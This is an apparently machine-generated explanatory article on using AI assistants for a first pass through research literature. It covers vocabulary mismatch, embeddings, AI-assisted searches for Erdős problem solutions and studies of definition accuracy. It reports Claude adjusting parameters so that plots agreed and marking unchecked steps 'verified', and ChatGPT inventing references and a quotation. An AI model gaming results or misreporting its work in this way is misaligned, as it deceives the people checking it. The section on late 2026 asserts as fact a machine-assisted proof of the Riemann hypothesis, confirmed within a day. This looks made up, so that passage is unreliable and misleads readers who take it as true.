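# AI assistants for a first pass through the research literature: what they help with, where they err, and how to check them

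## What a first pass is, and what assistants are said to do for it

A first pass is the opening stage of research, when the researcher has a question but has not yet read any source closely. Before close reading is worth the time, the researcher needs to know which field studies the question, the field's vocabulary, its central works, and some of what its specialists dispute. Newcomers tend to underrate the vocabulary. Different fields often have different names for the same idea. Statisticians write about ridge regression where applied mathematicians write about Tikhonov regularization, and someone who searches for only one name misses much of the work that uses the other.

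Researchers have long got this kind of orientation from other people. A professor sends a student to the library for a few weeks, and the student comes back with a summary, a reading list and answers to follow-up questions. A librarian knows the databases and subject headings, but usually not the field's disputes. A review article, in which a specialist surveys the work on a topic, covers the disputes too, but many topics have no review, and existing reviews go out of date. Search engines are fast and broad, but their results depend on the user's search terms, and someone new to a topic may not know the right ones. After finding one good paper, a researcher usually turns to citation tracking, which means following citations backward to the works it cites and forward to later works that cite it.

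Many researchers now begin by asking an AI assistant, a conversational language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Some librarians have added assistants to the older routine. In Project CORA's teaching exercise *AI might summarize it, can't think*, students get keywords from an assistant, search scholarly databases with them and track citations in both directions. They then compare the assistant's overview with the database results to look for gaps.

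### How an assistant produces an answer

*UW researchers answer common questions about language models like ChatGPT* (University of Washington, 2024) describes a language model as a giant mathematical function that is fairly good at predicting which words come next. The model learns to do this by training on a very large body of text. It also picks up a good deal of world knowledge from that text, which is why it can produce a correct definition of ridge regression.

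An assistant answers from memory when it relies only on its training and looks nothing up. Simon Willison (2023), in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, explains the weakness of this with the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A compressed picture keeps most of what a viewer wants to see but loses the exact bits. For a first pass, the name of a field and the ordinary meaning of its terms are part of the broad picture, since thousands of documents repeat them. The title, year and page of a particular article are closer to exact bits. Willison also relays a reader's point that the same question, asked twice, gets slightly different answers, so two people may get different reading lists.

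The alternative is retrieval, which means fetching documents by search and giving them to the model before it answers. As Willison describes it, the model produces a search query, and software runs the query through an ordinary search engine and copies text from the results into the prompt, where the user does not see it. The model then answers much as if the user had pasted the text in. The librarian Aaron Tay, in an essay against undergraduates' use of AI tools for literature reviews, distinguishes these "answer engines" from older search engines, which list documents and leave the reading to the user. A deep research system runs many searches by itself and writes a long report with citations. Harvard Agentic Science, a guide to AI tools from Harvard's physics site, estimates that one such report takes about 30 minutes.

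Retrieval changes what the model has to work with, but the model still composes the answer by prediction, and its training still shapes the result. The answer gets worse if the search misses the important paper, or if the prompt holds so much text that the important passage gets buried. Willison caught two search-based assistants from 2023, Bing and Bard, inserting invented material into passages that should have come entirely from their search results. Later assistants are much better, but they can still make such errors in the same way.

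A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as a plausible fact. The course notes *Large Language Models in Practice* attribute hallucinations to models producing fluent text whether or not it is true. Fluent statements in the training text are mostly true, so the model is right most of the time. But on obscure topics, recent events and anything that calls for precise recall, a fluent statement is more likely to be false. This affects researchers in particular, because their questions are often obscure and recent, and they need precise references.

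### Three claims

Advice on using an assistant for a first pass tends to combine three claims:

1. The assistant can point to the right area: the field, the search terms, the people and works to start with.
2. It can explain the terms that a newcomer meets there.
3. It is often wrong on complex matters, so the user must check its work.

All three appear in Harvard Agentic Science, which recommends the browser-based assistant as "a strong first stop for literature review" and rates it very good at defining terms and explaining equations, but still tells readers to check the citations in a deep research report. *A Student's Guide to Writing with ChatGPT*, written by Jay Dixit for OpenAI, suggests asking for relevant scholars, sources and search terms, and says students should always double-check the facts and read the primary sources. The University of Vermont Libraries' *Student guide ChatGPT*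 tells students to talk to ChatGPT as they would to an intern and to ask it for keywords, but not to ask the free version for a list of sources, because it will make them up.

These recommendations come from people who use or teach the tools (and in OpenAI's case sell them). They need testing one at a time, because an assistant could do well on one claim and badly on another. For example, it might name the right field but misreport that field's main dispute. A mistake under the first claim is also more serious than it looks, because a researcher sent to the wrong literature can check every later statement carefully and never notice. The statements may all be true of the wrong field. The third claim combines an observation about error rates with a piece of advice, and the advice can still hold if the error rate falls. If only one answer in fifty were wrong, a user who could not tell which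 one would still have to check the answers that mattered.

### The student comparison

People who work with assistants often sum up these claims by comparing the assistant to a junior colleague. The best-known comparison comes from Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In September 2024 Tao tried o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, on a hard problem in complex analysis, and wrote that working with it was roughly like advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. The model reached a correct and well-written solution only after many hints, did not find the key ideas itself and made some serious mistakes. Tao considered this an improvement on earlier models, which he thought were closer to an incompetent student.

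The phrase spread quickly, and Tao later qualified it. In follow-up posts, Tao apologised for implying that human students could be ranked on a single fixed scale of competence. Helping with an existing project is a small part of graduate study, and students who start out weak at it often become good. In an interview with *The Atlantic* that October, reprinted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), Tao said the wording "got misinterpreted". Tao explained that it referred to using the model as a research assistant for the tedious steps of a project, and did not equate the model with a student in every respect.

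Tao was also judging attempts at a proof, not literature searches, so his famous phrase is weak evidence for or against using assistants for a first pass.

Jeremy Morris, who studies Russia's informal economy, made a harsher comparison. In January 2026, in Postsocialism's *Doing Russia research with ChatGPT (it doesn’t end well)*, Morris wrote that ChatGPT, when asked to summarise a long and complex text, evades and bluffs like a "lazy and overconfident undergraduate student". Morris found it quite good on short texts. It did worse when Morris pasted in about 800 words of an unfinished article on Russian taxation and asked for a continuation with links to Russian-language sources. ChatGPT returned polished paragraphs and eight references, to newspapers, a website and a Moscow university. One passage attributed a quotation to a real researcher who does work on such topics. Morris was pleased,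 and tried the links only some days later. None led to a real source, and the quotation was also invented. Morris reckoned that the exercise took more time than it saved. One case cannot show how often references are false, but it does show that a reader who knows the subject can still be misled if they put off checking.

Two months later Tao was much more positive, and this time his assessment covered literature search. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), a report from a conference in Los Angeles, quotes him as saying that in mathematics and theoretical physics AI now "saves more time than it wastes". A search that used to take hours or weeks in databases and libraries now returns a useful map of the relevant papers within minutes, so Tao's papers have fuller references. In the transcript in OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Tao says that literature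 search with deep research tools "has surpassed traditional searches". He had also seen such tools find earlier solutions to supposedly open problems of Paul Erdős. He had still not found AI useful for the deepest part of solving a problem, which is usually done with pen and paper or with a colleague.

An OpenAI employee moderated the conversation and the company published both accounts, which is a reason for some caution, though Tao has criticised the company freely since. A bigger limitation is that Tao can look at a list of papers in analysis and see within seconds which ones belong there. "Saves more time than it wastes" describes the balance for someone who can check results quickly, which a newcomer to a field can't do. Morris and Tao also used different tools, a free chatbot in one case and deep research tools in the other, so their verdicts conflict less than they seem to.

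### Where the comparison fails

A supervisor can ask a student what they read, but an assistant that answers from memory has no record of which documents shaped its answer. If the user asks for its sources, it generates a list the same way it generates everything else. Morris's eight references are an example. Retrieval fixes much of this, because the user can open the documents the system fetched, but it does not show which sentences of the answer are based on those documents and which on training.

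Students also learn from correction. In the *Atlantic* interview, Tao said that an AI apologises when told its approach does not work and may change course for a while, but sometimes returns to what it tried before. A new session goes "back to square one". Tao was more patient with students because even one who fails completely may improve. Newer tools partly address this problem by keeping notes and standing instructions between sessions. Matthew Schwartz used both and reports in *Vibe physics*, a March 2026 essay on Anthropic's website, that they helped only a little with the most important problem, which was that the model wrote "verified" beside steps it had not checked.

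Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, ran perhaps the most careful test so far of the comparison between AI assistants and students, by supervising Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation of the kind Harvard gives to second-year graduate students. Schwartz chose a problem with a known method, to be able to check each step, and communicated with Claude only through text prompts. Producing a publishable paper took two weeks and 110 drafts, compared with an estimated one to two years with a student. Schwartz placed the model at second-year level, but much of the essay describes behaviour that would not be accepted from a second-year student. After three days Claude had produced a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots. When Schwartz read it, it turned out that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. Schwartz remarks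 that a graduate student would never have handed over a complete draft after three days and called it perfect.

The central formula was wrong too. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it, and because it looked natural, Schwartz needed hours to establish that it was the problem. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* quotes Tao describing the same pattern in a 2025 podcast. He said the errors in AI proofs are subtle but, once found, "really stupid", and of a kind no human would have made. An assistant writes just as smoothly when it is wrong, without the warning signs that usually come with a beginner's errors. A student who has not understood a paper writes vaguely about it, or misuses a term two lines before the error, and an experienced supervisor slows down there.

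In other ways the comparison with a student understates what the assistant can do. No student has read across as many fields, and a cross-check that might take a student two weeks to learn took Claude about five minutes once Schwartz had named it. Assistants may do better than students even at literature reviews. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* covers OpenScholar, a retrieval system whose reviews cost between one and five US cents each. Its developers still say that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

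By late 2026, the comparison was out of date as a measure of ability, at least in mathematics. In September, 25 Fields medallists signed a declaration stating that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

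AI's success with proofs does not automatically carry over to literature work. *Math 2.0* (2026), a set of slides by Tao from October, attributes AI's rapid progress on proofs to the fact that anyone can verify a proof objectively, that a proof needs no data from the physical world, and that good training material is plentiful. Tao calls AI performance "extremely jagged" and says it remains inadequate on tasks that are subjective or short of data. A first pass falls somewhere between these tasks and proofs. Most of the literature is digital, and a user can check whether a paper exists. But no program can certify that five particular works are the central ones, or that specialists really disagree about a point, and a small field may have little text to learn from.

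The student comparison holds only as a rule for handling an assistant's work. A supervisor checks a new student's report, however bright the student is, because nobody else has vouched for it yet. At the March event, Tao said that the more stringently people verify AI's work, the more AI they can usefully use. Alpöge's proof came with a mechanical check on every line, but a first pass has to be checked by the person who asked the question, who does not know the field yet.

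## Finding the field and the vocabulary a problem belongs to

A newcomer who does not know the specialists' words can miss the right article even when it is in the database. For example, someone might ask, "Can what you eat stop your fingers turning white in the cold?" A controlled trial published in a medical journal in 1989 bears directly on this question, but its title, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, shares only the word "in" with it.

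### The vocabulary problem

Information scientists call this the vocabulary problem. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues measured it in a classic 1987 paper, *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, by studying the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. So if a system accepts only one name for each thing, users who type the first word that comes to mind will fail at least four times in five. The researchers report, in a passage reproduced by the blogger Patrick Durusau, that long lists of alternative names raised success rates by a factor of three to five.

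Their subjects were naming things for a computer, not searching for articles. An article contains thousands of words, so a full-text search has more chances of a match. But many databases search mainly titles, abstracts and subject headings, which are short and use the specialists' terms.

Specialisation can also keep whole bodies of research apart. In the 1980s Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed a link between two medical literatures. One reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease, which turns the fingers white. Together they suggested that fish oil might help these patients. But neither literature cited the other, and no later article cited both, so possibly nobody had considered them together. Swanson published the inference in 1986. Doctors at Albany Medical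 College then tested fish oil on 32 patients, and Swanson quoted their conclusion that it may improve tolerance to cold and delay the spasm in the blood vessels. One trial of 32 people is weak medical evidence, but it shows that the idea was worth testing.

In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) list seven such cases, all from biomedicine. In two of them, the literatures already referred to each other and only a particular link was missing. To find more cases, they wrote Arrowsmith, a program that listed the words appearing in article titles from both of two literatures, excluding about 5,000 common words. Someone who knew the subject then judged which shared words were meaningful. Because the program matched words, it could not find links that the two fields described in different terms. Language models can help find these links because they relate texts by how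 people use words as well as by the words themselves.

### How a loose description leads to the right terms

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A neural network produces it, and training adjusts the network until texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and most have no meaning that a person could name. For illustration, suppose there are only three, which measure how much a text concerns blood circulation, food and decorating:

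| Text | Circulation | Food | Decorating | Words shared with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can what you eat stop your fingers turning white in the cold?" | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| "Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon" | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| "How to stop white paint cracking in the cold" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. The calculation multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each list. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 3 for the question and 5 for each title.

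- Question and trial: (2×3 + 2×4 + 1×0) / (3×5) = 14/15 ≈ 0.93
- Question and paint: (2×0 + 2×0 + 1×5) / (3×5) = 5/15 ≈ 0.33

A search that counts shared words ranks the paint article first, while a search by cosine similarity ranks the trial first. Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the vectors, so a long article and a short title on the same subject can score alike. A high score means only that two texts are about similar things. An article reporting that fish oil works would have almost the same embedding as one reporting that it doesn't.

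Some search tools rank documents in this way. A chat model also represents text as lists of numbers internally, but it gets from lay words to specialist ones by predicting text. For the question about fingers, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The user describes the problem in ordinary words, with any details that might matter.
2. The model produces the kind of text that usually follows such a description. Many web pages contain a patient's account of this complaint and a doctor's reply, so a likely answer includes "Raynaud's phenomenon", "vasospasm" (a sudden narrowing of blood vessels) and "rheumatology", one of the specialties that treat it.
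3. The model, or the user, turns these terms into a search. "What you eat" becomes fish oil, omega-3 fatty acids and eicosapentaenoic acid, and the query might be: (Raynaud OR vasospasm) AND ("fish oil" OR "omega-3" OR eicosapentaenoic). The 1989 trial matches both halves.
4. The results supply more vocabulary. The trial's abstract distinguishes primary from secondary Raynaud's phenomenon, so the next search can ask about each separately.

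Step 3 is a partial check on step 2. The database returns little if the model has made up a term or picked one that hardly anybody uses, but a real term from the wrong field returns plenty of articles, with no sign of the mistake. For example, someone who has worked with power tools for years may have white fingers because of vibration. Specialists in occupational medicine study this condition as "hand-arm vibration syndrome", but the model is unlikely to bring up that literature if the user never mentions the tools. It therefore helps to ask the model for several candidate fields and the facts that would decide between them.

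In *Large Language Models in Math* (2025), Aaron Pixton describes using a language model to search for papers on a suspected result. Pixton suspected that every connected graph, meaning a network of points and links, comes with a natural space of polynomials whose dimension equals the number of the graph's spanning trees (the ways of keeping just enough links to hold the network together). This is hard to express as a search query. The model suggested a few papers, which included exactly what Pixton wanted. Pixton adds that the model's summaries of such papers very often get details wrong, so the papers still need reading.

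*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) provides another example. It is largely OpenAI's report on its own model, with contributions from outside academics, and it is a collection of case studies, so it can show what is possible but not how often it happens. In the chapter on literature search, Nikita Zhivotovskiy of the University of California, Berkeley, describes a new theorem about "ratio covers", which came out of a problem in statistics. With a factor of 2, for example, a small set of points is a ratio cover of a larger set if, for every point in the larger set, some point in the small one is at least half as large in every coordinate. Zhivotovskiy's group did not know where else the idea might be useful, and finding out would normally have meant asking several experts and getting lucky.

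GPT-5 replied after eight minutes that a ratio cover is essentially an "approximate Pareto set" from multi-objective optimisation. In that field, the points are options and their coordinates are scores on different goals. An approximate Pareto set is a list that contains, for any possible option, one that is nearly as good on every goal. The model pointed to a paper on the subject from 2000. Zhivotovskiy writes that the paper looked unrelated at first and that a reader could have mistaken it for a hallucination. Only working through its proof showed the connection, which then led the group to extend their theorem and improve on the classical bounds in one class of problems. Zhivotovskiy was well placed to see the match because he had just helped prove the theorem, but a newcomer might have dismissed the same answer.

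### The Erdős problems

The most extensive record of AI systems finding forgotten work concerns the more than a thousand problems that Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left scattered across his papers. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, launched a website in 2023 to collect them. The solutions are scattered too, and some mathematicians had solved an Erdős problem without knowing it, so "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution.

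In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the Erdős Problems website and came across problem 339, which seemed too straightforward to be still unsolved. It concerns a set of whole numbers from which one can build every sufficiently large number by adding at most *r* members. The question is whether the sums of exactly *r* different members must make up a non-vanishing share of all whole numbers. In the past, Sawhney would have searched Google until a reference turned up, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. This time Sawhney gave ChatGPT a screenshot of the problem's page, and the first query returned a published solution. Finding it by hand would have been slow, because Erdős had posed the problem in a 100-page paper full of other problems, and about 700 later works cite that paper.

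Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and they gave GPT-5 every problem with the status "open". Each prompt contained a link or screenshot and an instruction to search for a solution or partial progress despite the "open" label. GPT-5 also filtered the responses. Bubeck and colleagues report that the searches found published solutions to ten problems, including 339, and noteworthy partial results on ten more.

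A keyword search would have missed the solution to Problem 515, because the problem and the paper that solves it share almost no searchable wording. The problem is whether every non-polynomial function *f* that is differentiable everywhere on the complex plane has a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*|<sup>−λ</sup> is finite for every positive λ. The solution is in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. That paper studies integrals of e<sup>−*F*</sup>, where *F* is "subharmonic", meaning that its value at the centre of any circle is at most its average around the circle. The logarithm of |*f*| is subharmonic, and setting *F* = λ log|*f*| turns e<sup>−*F*</sup> into |*f*|<sup>−λ</sup>, so the paper's result covers the problem. Sawhney and Sellke still had to read the paper closely, because log|*f*| falls to minus infinity wherever *f* is zero, and the paper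 solves the problem only if its definition of "subharmonic" allows this.

Problem 1043 was hard to find in the literature because the mathematician Christian Pommerenke had dealt with it in 1961 in a side comment between two theorems. Even the published review of that paper overlooked the comment. Most of the work was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it. In *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*, Metz quotes Bloom as saying of a German paper that the model found, "I never would have found it on my own."

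Sawhney and Sellke write that the references were generally accurate and easy to verify, and that they saw no case of GPT-5 pretending to have found a correct one, though it was sometimes "overly enthusiastic" about partial progress. They do not say how many candidate papers they had to discard, so a reader cannot judge the time saved.

OpenAI staff overstated these results in public. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke wrote accurately that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", but Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing. Weil deleted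 the post, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

The confusion came from the words "found", which can mean either located or worked out, and "open", which had a narrower meaning on Bloom's site than elsewhere in mathematics. Newcomers to any field can make the second mistake, because they see no reason to look up a familiar word that has a special meaning there. Bloom's correction also contains the best outside evidence that the searches were useful. Bloom had every reason to play them down, but confirmed that the references solved the problems and called the model's literature searching "useful and impressive".

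Mathematicians kept using AI in this way. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, counted the entries in a community register, started by Tao, of AI work on Erdős problems. By 30 June 2026 it held 84 records of AI-assisted literature search, covering 77 problems. These counts do not show how often such searches succeed, because the register is selective, includes partial and incorrect results, and does not give the number of problems that people tried.

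In a Google DeepMind project in December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran an agent built on the Gemini model on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site still listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). The agent's own checker passed 212 responses as possibly correct. Human mathematicians could clearly judge 200 of these, and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of the 63 answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one, which left 13 that correctly answered the intended problem.

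Five of the 13 solutions seemed to be new. The other eight problems already had solutions in the literature, and the study's abstract describes all eight as cases of identifying earlier work. But the agent found the earlier solution for only five of them. For the other three (problems 397, 659 and 1089), it worked out a proof, and people later found an earlier published one. Most of the eight problems were probably on Bloom's site in October, when Sawhney and Sellke ran their searches. If so, GPT-5 missed those solutions too.

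The mathematicians took longer to establish whether a solution was already known than whether it was correct. The count of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as they and outside experts found earlier work or flaws in the problem statements, and it may have fallen again since. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports four problems solved and nine old solutions found in the study.

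These results all concern a later step than the one a newcomer starts with. An Erdős problem is an exact statement in a known field, and the people running the searches could recognise a solution. The evidence on the earlier step, going from a vague question to the name of a field, consists of individual cases like Pixton's and Zhivotovskiy's.

### When a search finds nothing

When a search turns up a paper, the researcher can open it and see whether it answers the question, losing some reading time if it doesn't. An empty result can't be checked this way. Perhaps no such work exists, but the search may also have used the wrong terms, or the answer may be in a side remark or somewhere the search engine doesn't cover.

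Several people have announced new AI proofs after searches of this kind. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with Liam Price, posted a solution to Erdős problem 333, which they believed was the first open Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. The DeepMind agent had already found that paper, so a second tool would have caught the mistake. Barreto asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches and, Quanta Magazine reports, said this was the second time it had happened to him.

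The answer to a research problem can be in an unexpected place. The DeepMind agent found a simple counterexample to Erdős problem 397, and a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and a proof-checking system found one separately. The problem turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, so a search of research journals would have missed it. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, counts it among the "low-hanging" Erdős problems. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that they were answering Erdős.

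Experts make this mistake too. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of Erdős problem 281 "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. Feng and colleagues later listed 281 among the results that were already in the literature, although the AI's proof differed from earlier ones. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten questions from their own unpublished work, after testing the questions on language models to check that no answers were already available. Somebody soon found a partial proof for one question on an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the Fields medallist who had set it.

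The register suggests how common this is. It lists 57 problems on which AI worked largely alone and no comparable literature has been found, and 24 on which such literature was found afterwards. If the two groups don't overlap, someone had already solved the problem, or come close, in about three cases out of ten, and the share will rise if people find more. The share probably depends on how obscure the problems are. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and forgotten, and names three exceptions. One is the unit distance problem, which had been well known since 1946 when an OpenAI model solved it in May 2026. An earlier solution to a famous problem is unlikely to have gone unnoticed for decades, but much of what researchers ask about is closer to the forgotten kind.

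An empty search is only weak evidence that no solution exists, as a rough calculation shows. The DeepMind agent located five of the eight earlier solutions now known, so suppose that a search finds an existing solution five times in eight. A researcher who starts with a 50 percent chance that a solution exists should, after one empty search, still put that chance at about 27 percent (0.5 × 3/8, divided by 0.5 × 3/8 + 0.5). A second, fully independent search that also came up empty would lower this to about 12 percent. In practice the second search is rarely independent, because it often covers the same databases with similar terms. The five-in-eight figure is also on the high side, since it leaves out earlier solutions that nobody has found yet.

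The wording of the request matters as well. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 to answer a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, it produced an elegant proof of one half of the result, and they proved the other half themselves. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the full answer almost three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. When they asked for information about the question in a new session, the model named Alon's paper. Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model reproduces something from its training without crediting the source. Asking for an answer and asking for existing work can produce different results, so a researcher on a first pass should do both.

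Bloom, Tao and others now post their failed searches on the problem pages, with the name of the model they used. Bubeck and colleagues call such a record a "soft certificate" that the published literature probably contains no solution. It becomes more convincing as more people add searches with different tools and wording. Mathematicians are also building search engines for theorems. Jiang and colleagues describe PriorProof, a test of whether a proof technique already occurs in a dated collection of computer-checked proofs. They warn that absence from the collection does not show that the technique is new.

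If an assistant names a field and three papers, the user can look them up within minutes. A claim that little research exists on the question is harder to check, because few fields outside mathematics keep a public list of failed searches and a newcomer usually has only the assistant's word for it. Before believing this claim, the user should describe the problem again in different words, ask what other fields might call it, and search under those names.

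## Explaining unfamiliar terms and papers

Once a newcomer has found the right papers, the next obstacle is usually the papers' vocabulary. Assistants are most reliable when explaining standard terms, because many documents explain each one. Training pushes the model towards what those explanations share, so a mistake in one does little harm. This only works if the explanations exist and mostly agree.

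### Where definitions go wrong

Some technical terms mean different things in different fields. In measurement, "precision" means how closely repeated measurements agree. A bathroom scale that shows 82.1, 82.0 and 82.1 kg for a person who weighs 75 kg is precise but wrong. For search tools, precision is the share of returned items that are relevant. If a search returns 12 papers and 4 are relevant, its precision is 4/12, or about 0.33. If 6 relevant papers exist in total, its "recall", the share of them that it found, is 4/6, or about 0.67.

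Nieman Lab's *Making sense of science* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 picked out jargon in scientific abstracts with high recall but low precision, meaning that it found most of the words readers wanted explained, along with many they already knew. A reader from a laboratory who asks an assistant what "precision" means may get the measurement sense and wrongly conclude that GPT-4 picks different words each time. The reader might then run it several times and keep the words that recur, which would not help. Looking the word up doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the definition is correct in its own field. It is safer to paste in the whole sentence and name the field it comes from.

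Newly coined terms cause a different problem. If the training text contains few or no explanations of a term, the model tends to fall back on the everyday meaning of the words. In the same project, GPT-4 explained "CodeContests", the name of a dataset, as coding contests in general. *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract* (2025) estimates that about 16 percent of software engineering abstracts, give or take 10 points, leave an important term unexplained. One abstract reports that a model is "91.7% lucid and 72.2% laconic". In research on modelling languages, "lucid" means roughly that no symbol stands for two concepts, and "laconic" that no concept has two symbols, but the everyday meanings, clear and brief, almost make sense there too.

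When a term is disputed, a single definition hides the dispute. In *SciDef*, Kučera, Mandl and colleagues (2026) note that papers often define the same scientific concept inconsistently. They collected 268 definitions stated in 75 papers and tested how well 16 language models could extract them. The set-up with the best coverage found a match for 86.4 percent of the definitions, but it also extracted too many passages as definitions. A newcomer who suspects a dispute can ask an assistant which authors use the term in which sense, then look for the definitions in their papers.

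For terms with an official definition, an official glossary may be a better place to start than an AI assistant. *The Accuracy, Robustness, and Readability of LLM-Generated Sustainability-Related Word Definitions* (2025) compares models' definitions with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's definitions were shorter and easier to read than those of every model tested.

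### How accurate the definitions are, and whether they help

*De-jargonizing Science for Journalists with GPT-4* (Nishal, Lee and Diakopoulos, 2024), the research paper behind the Nieman Lab article, tested GPT-4's definitions of terms from 64 computer-science preprints. Two of its authors marked the terms they found hard in each abstract, 357 in all. GPT-4 defined each term twice, once with only the abstract and once with passages retrieved from the full paper. The same two authors judged 96.6 percent of the definitions accurate with the abstract alone and 93.5 percent with retrieval.

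The gap between the two scores is smaller than it looks, though it is surprising that more text gave the lower one. GPT-4 got 12 terms wrong with the abstract and 14 with retrieval, and most of the remaining difference comes from terms for which the retrieval system gave no definition. With no context, GPT-4 did so much worse in a pilot that the researchers did not run a full test. This is the best evidence for pasting in the abstract rather than asking about a bare term. The judges were assessing definitions of terms they had themselves marked as hard to understand, which weakens the study.

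An accurate definition is useful only if it helps the reader understand. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested comprehension in 50 people with no medical training, using abstracts from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. For three abstracts, participants read the plain-language summary that Cochrane's experts had written. For three others, they asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a summary tailored to them. On comprehension questions, they averaged 9.03 out of 12 with the experts' summaries and 9.83 with the chatbot. Twenty-seven people did better with the chatbot and 13 did worse.

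The expert summaries always came first, so practice may account for some of the gain. The chatbot summaries also differed in length and style, and asking questions may help whatever the answers are. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Guo and others in 2025, in which readers understood human-written summaries better than model-written ones, though they rated the two about equally. The chance to ask questions may explain the different results, but neither study isolates that effect.

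Tailoring an explanation to the reader also made it harder to verify. Chan and colleagues checked the explanations that models added from outside the abstract against five short passages from the medical literature. With GPT-5.2, the passages supported 64 percent of these additions in a general summary and 51 percent when the prompt included facts about the reader. Statements taken from the abstract itself were supported at least 95 percent of the time in both versions. Five passages can't cover everything, so an unsupported addition may still be true. But much of what a newcomer asks for is background, which can't be checked against the paper being explained.

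On a first pass, simplification can remove technical terms that a newcomer needs to learn. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other technical fields preferred the model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. The model had made some passages easier by replacing terms such as "latent variables" and "NP-hard" with general phrases, which are less exact and useless as search terms. A newcomer can ask the assistant to keep each technical term and explain it in plain words.

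### Reading whole papers with a model

Researchers seem to value this help most outside their own subject. Five of the six graduate researchers interviewed for *TreeReader* (2025) used language models to summarise papers, and they found the summaries mainly useful for papers outside their core field.

In an experiment published in 2024 as *Evaluating Large Language Models on Academic Literature Understanding and Review*, Wang, Hu and colleagues gave 48 graduate students and research assistants in China material on human factors in transport, which none of them had studied. Participants answered five questions about a five-page paper and wrote a review of about 500 words on a set topic. They did each task twice with different material, once in 20 minutes and once in 10. They could use a web browser and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Two senior PhD students from the field graded the work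 out of 100.

The answers about a paper averaged 66 when participants had 20 minutes and 59 when they had 10, while the reviews averaged 41 and 35, respectively. The half of the participants who had watched a video about ChatGPT's limitations used more of their time than the others, but their grades were not significantly better.

These results can't show whether ChatGPT helped, because no group had to work without it. But some people chose not to use ChatGPT's responses in the paper-reading task, so the published scores allow a rough comparison. With 20 minutes, the 38 who used the responses averaged 68 and the 10 who did not averaged 57. With 10 minutes, the averages were 59 and 57. The groups were small and may have differed in other ways. Still, the scores are consistent with the interviews, in which participants said they were more willing to examine what ChatGPT had written when they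 had more time.

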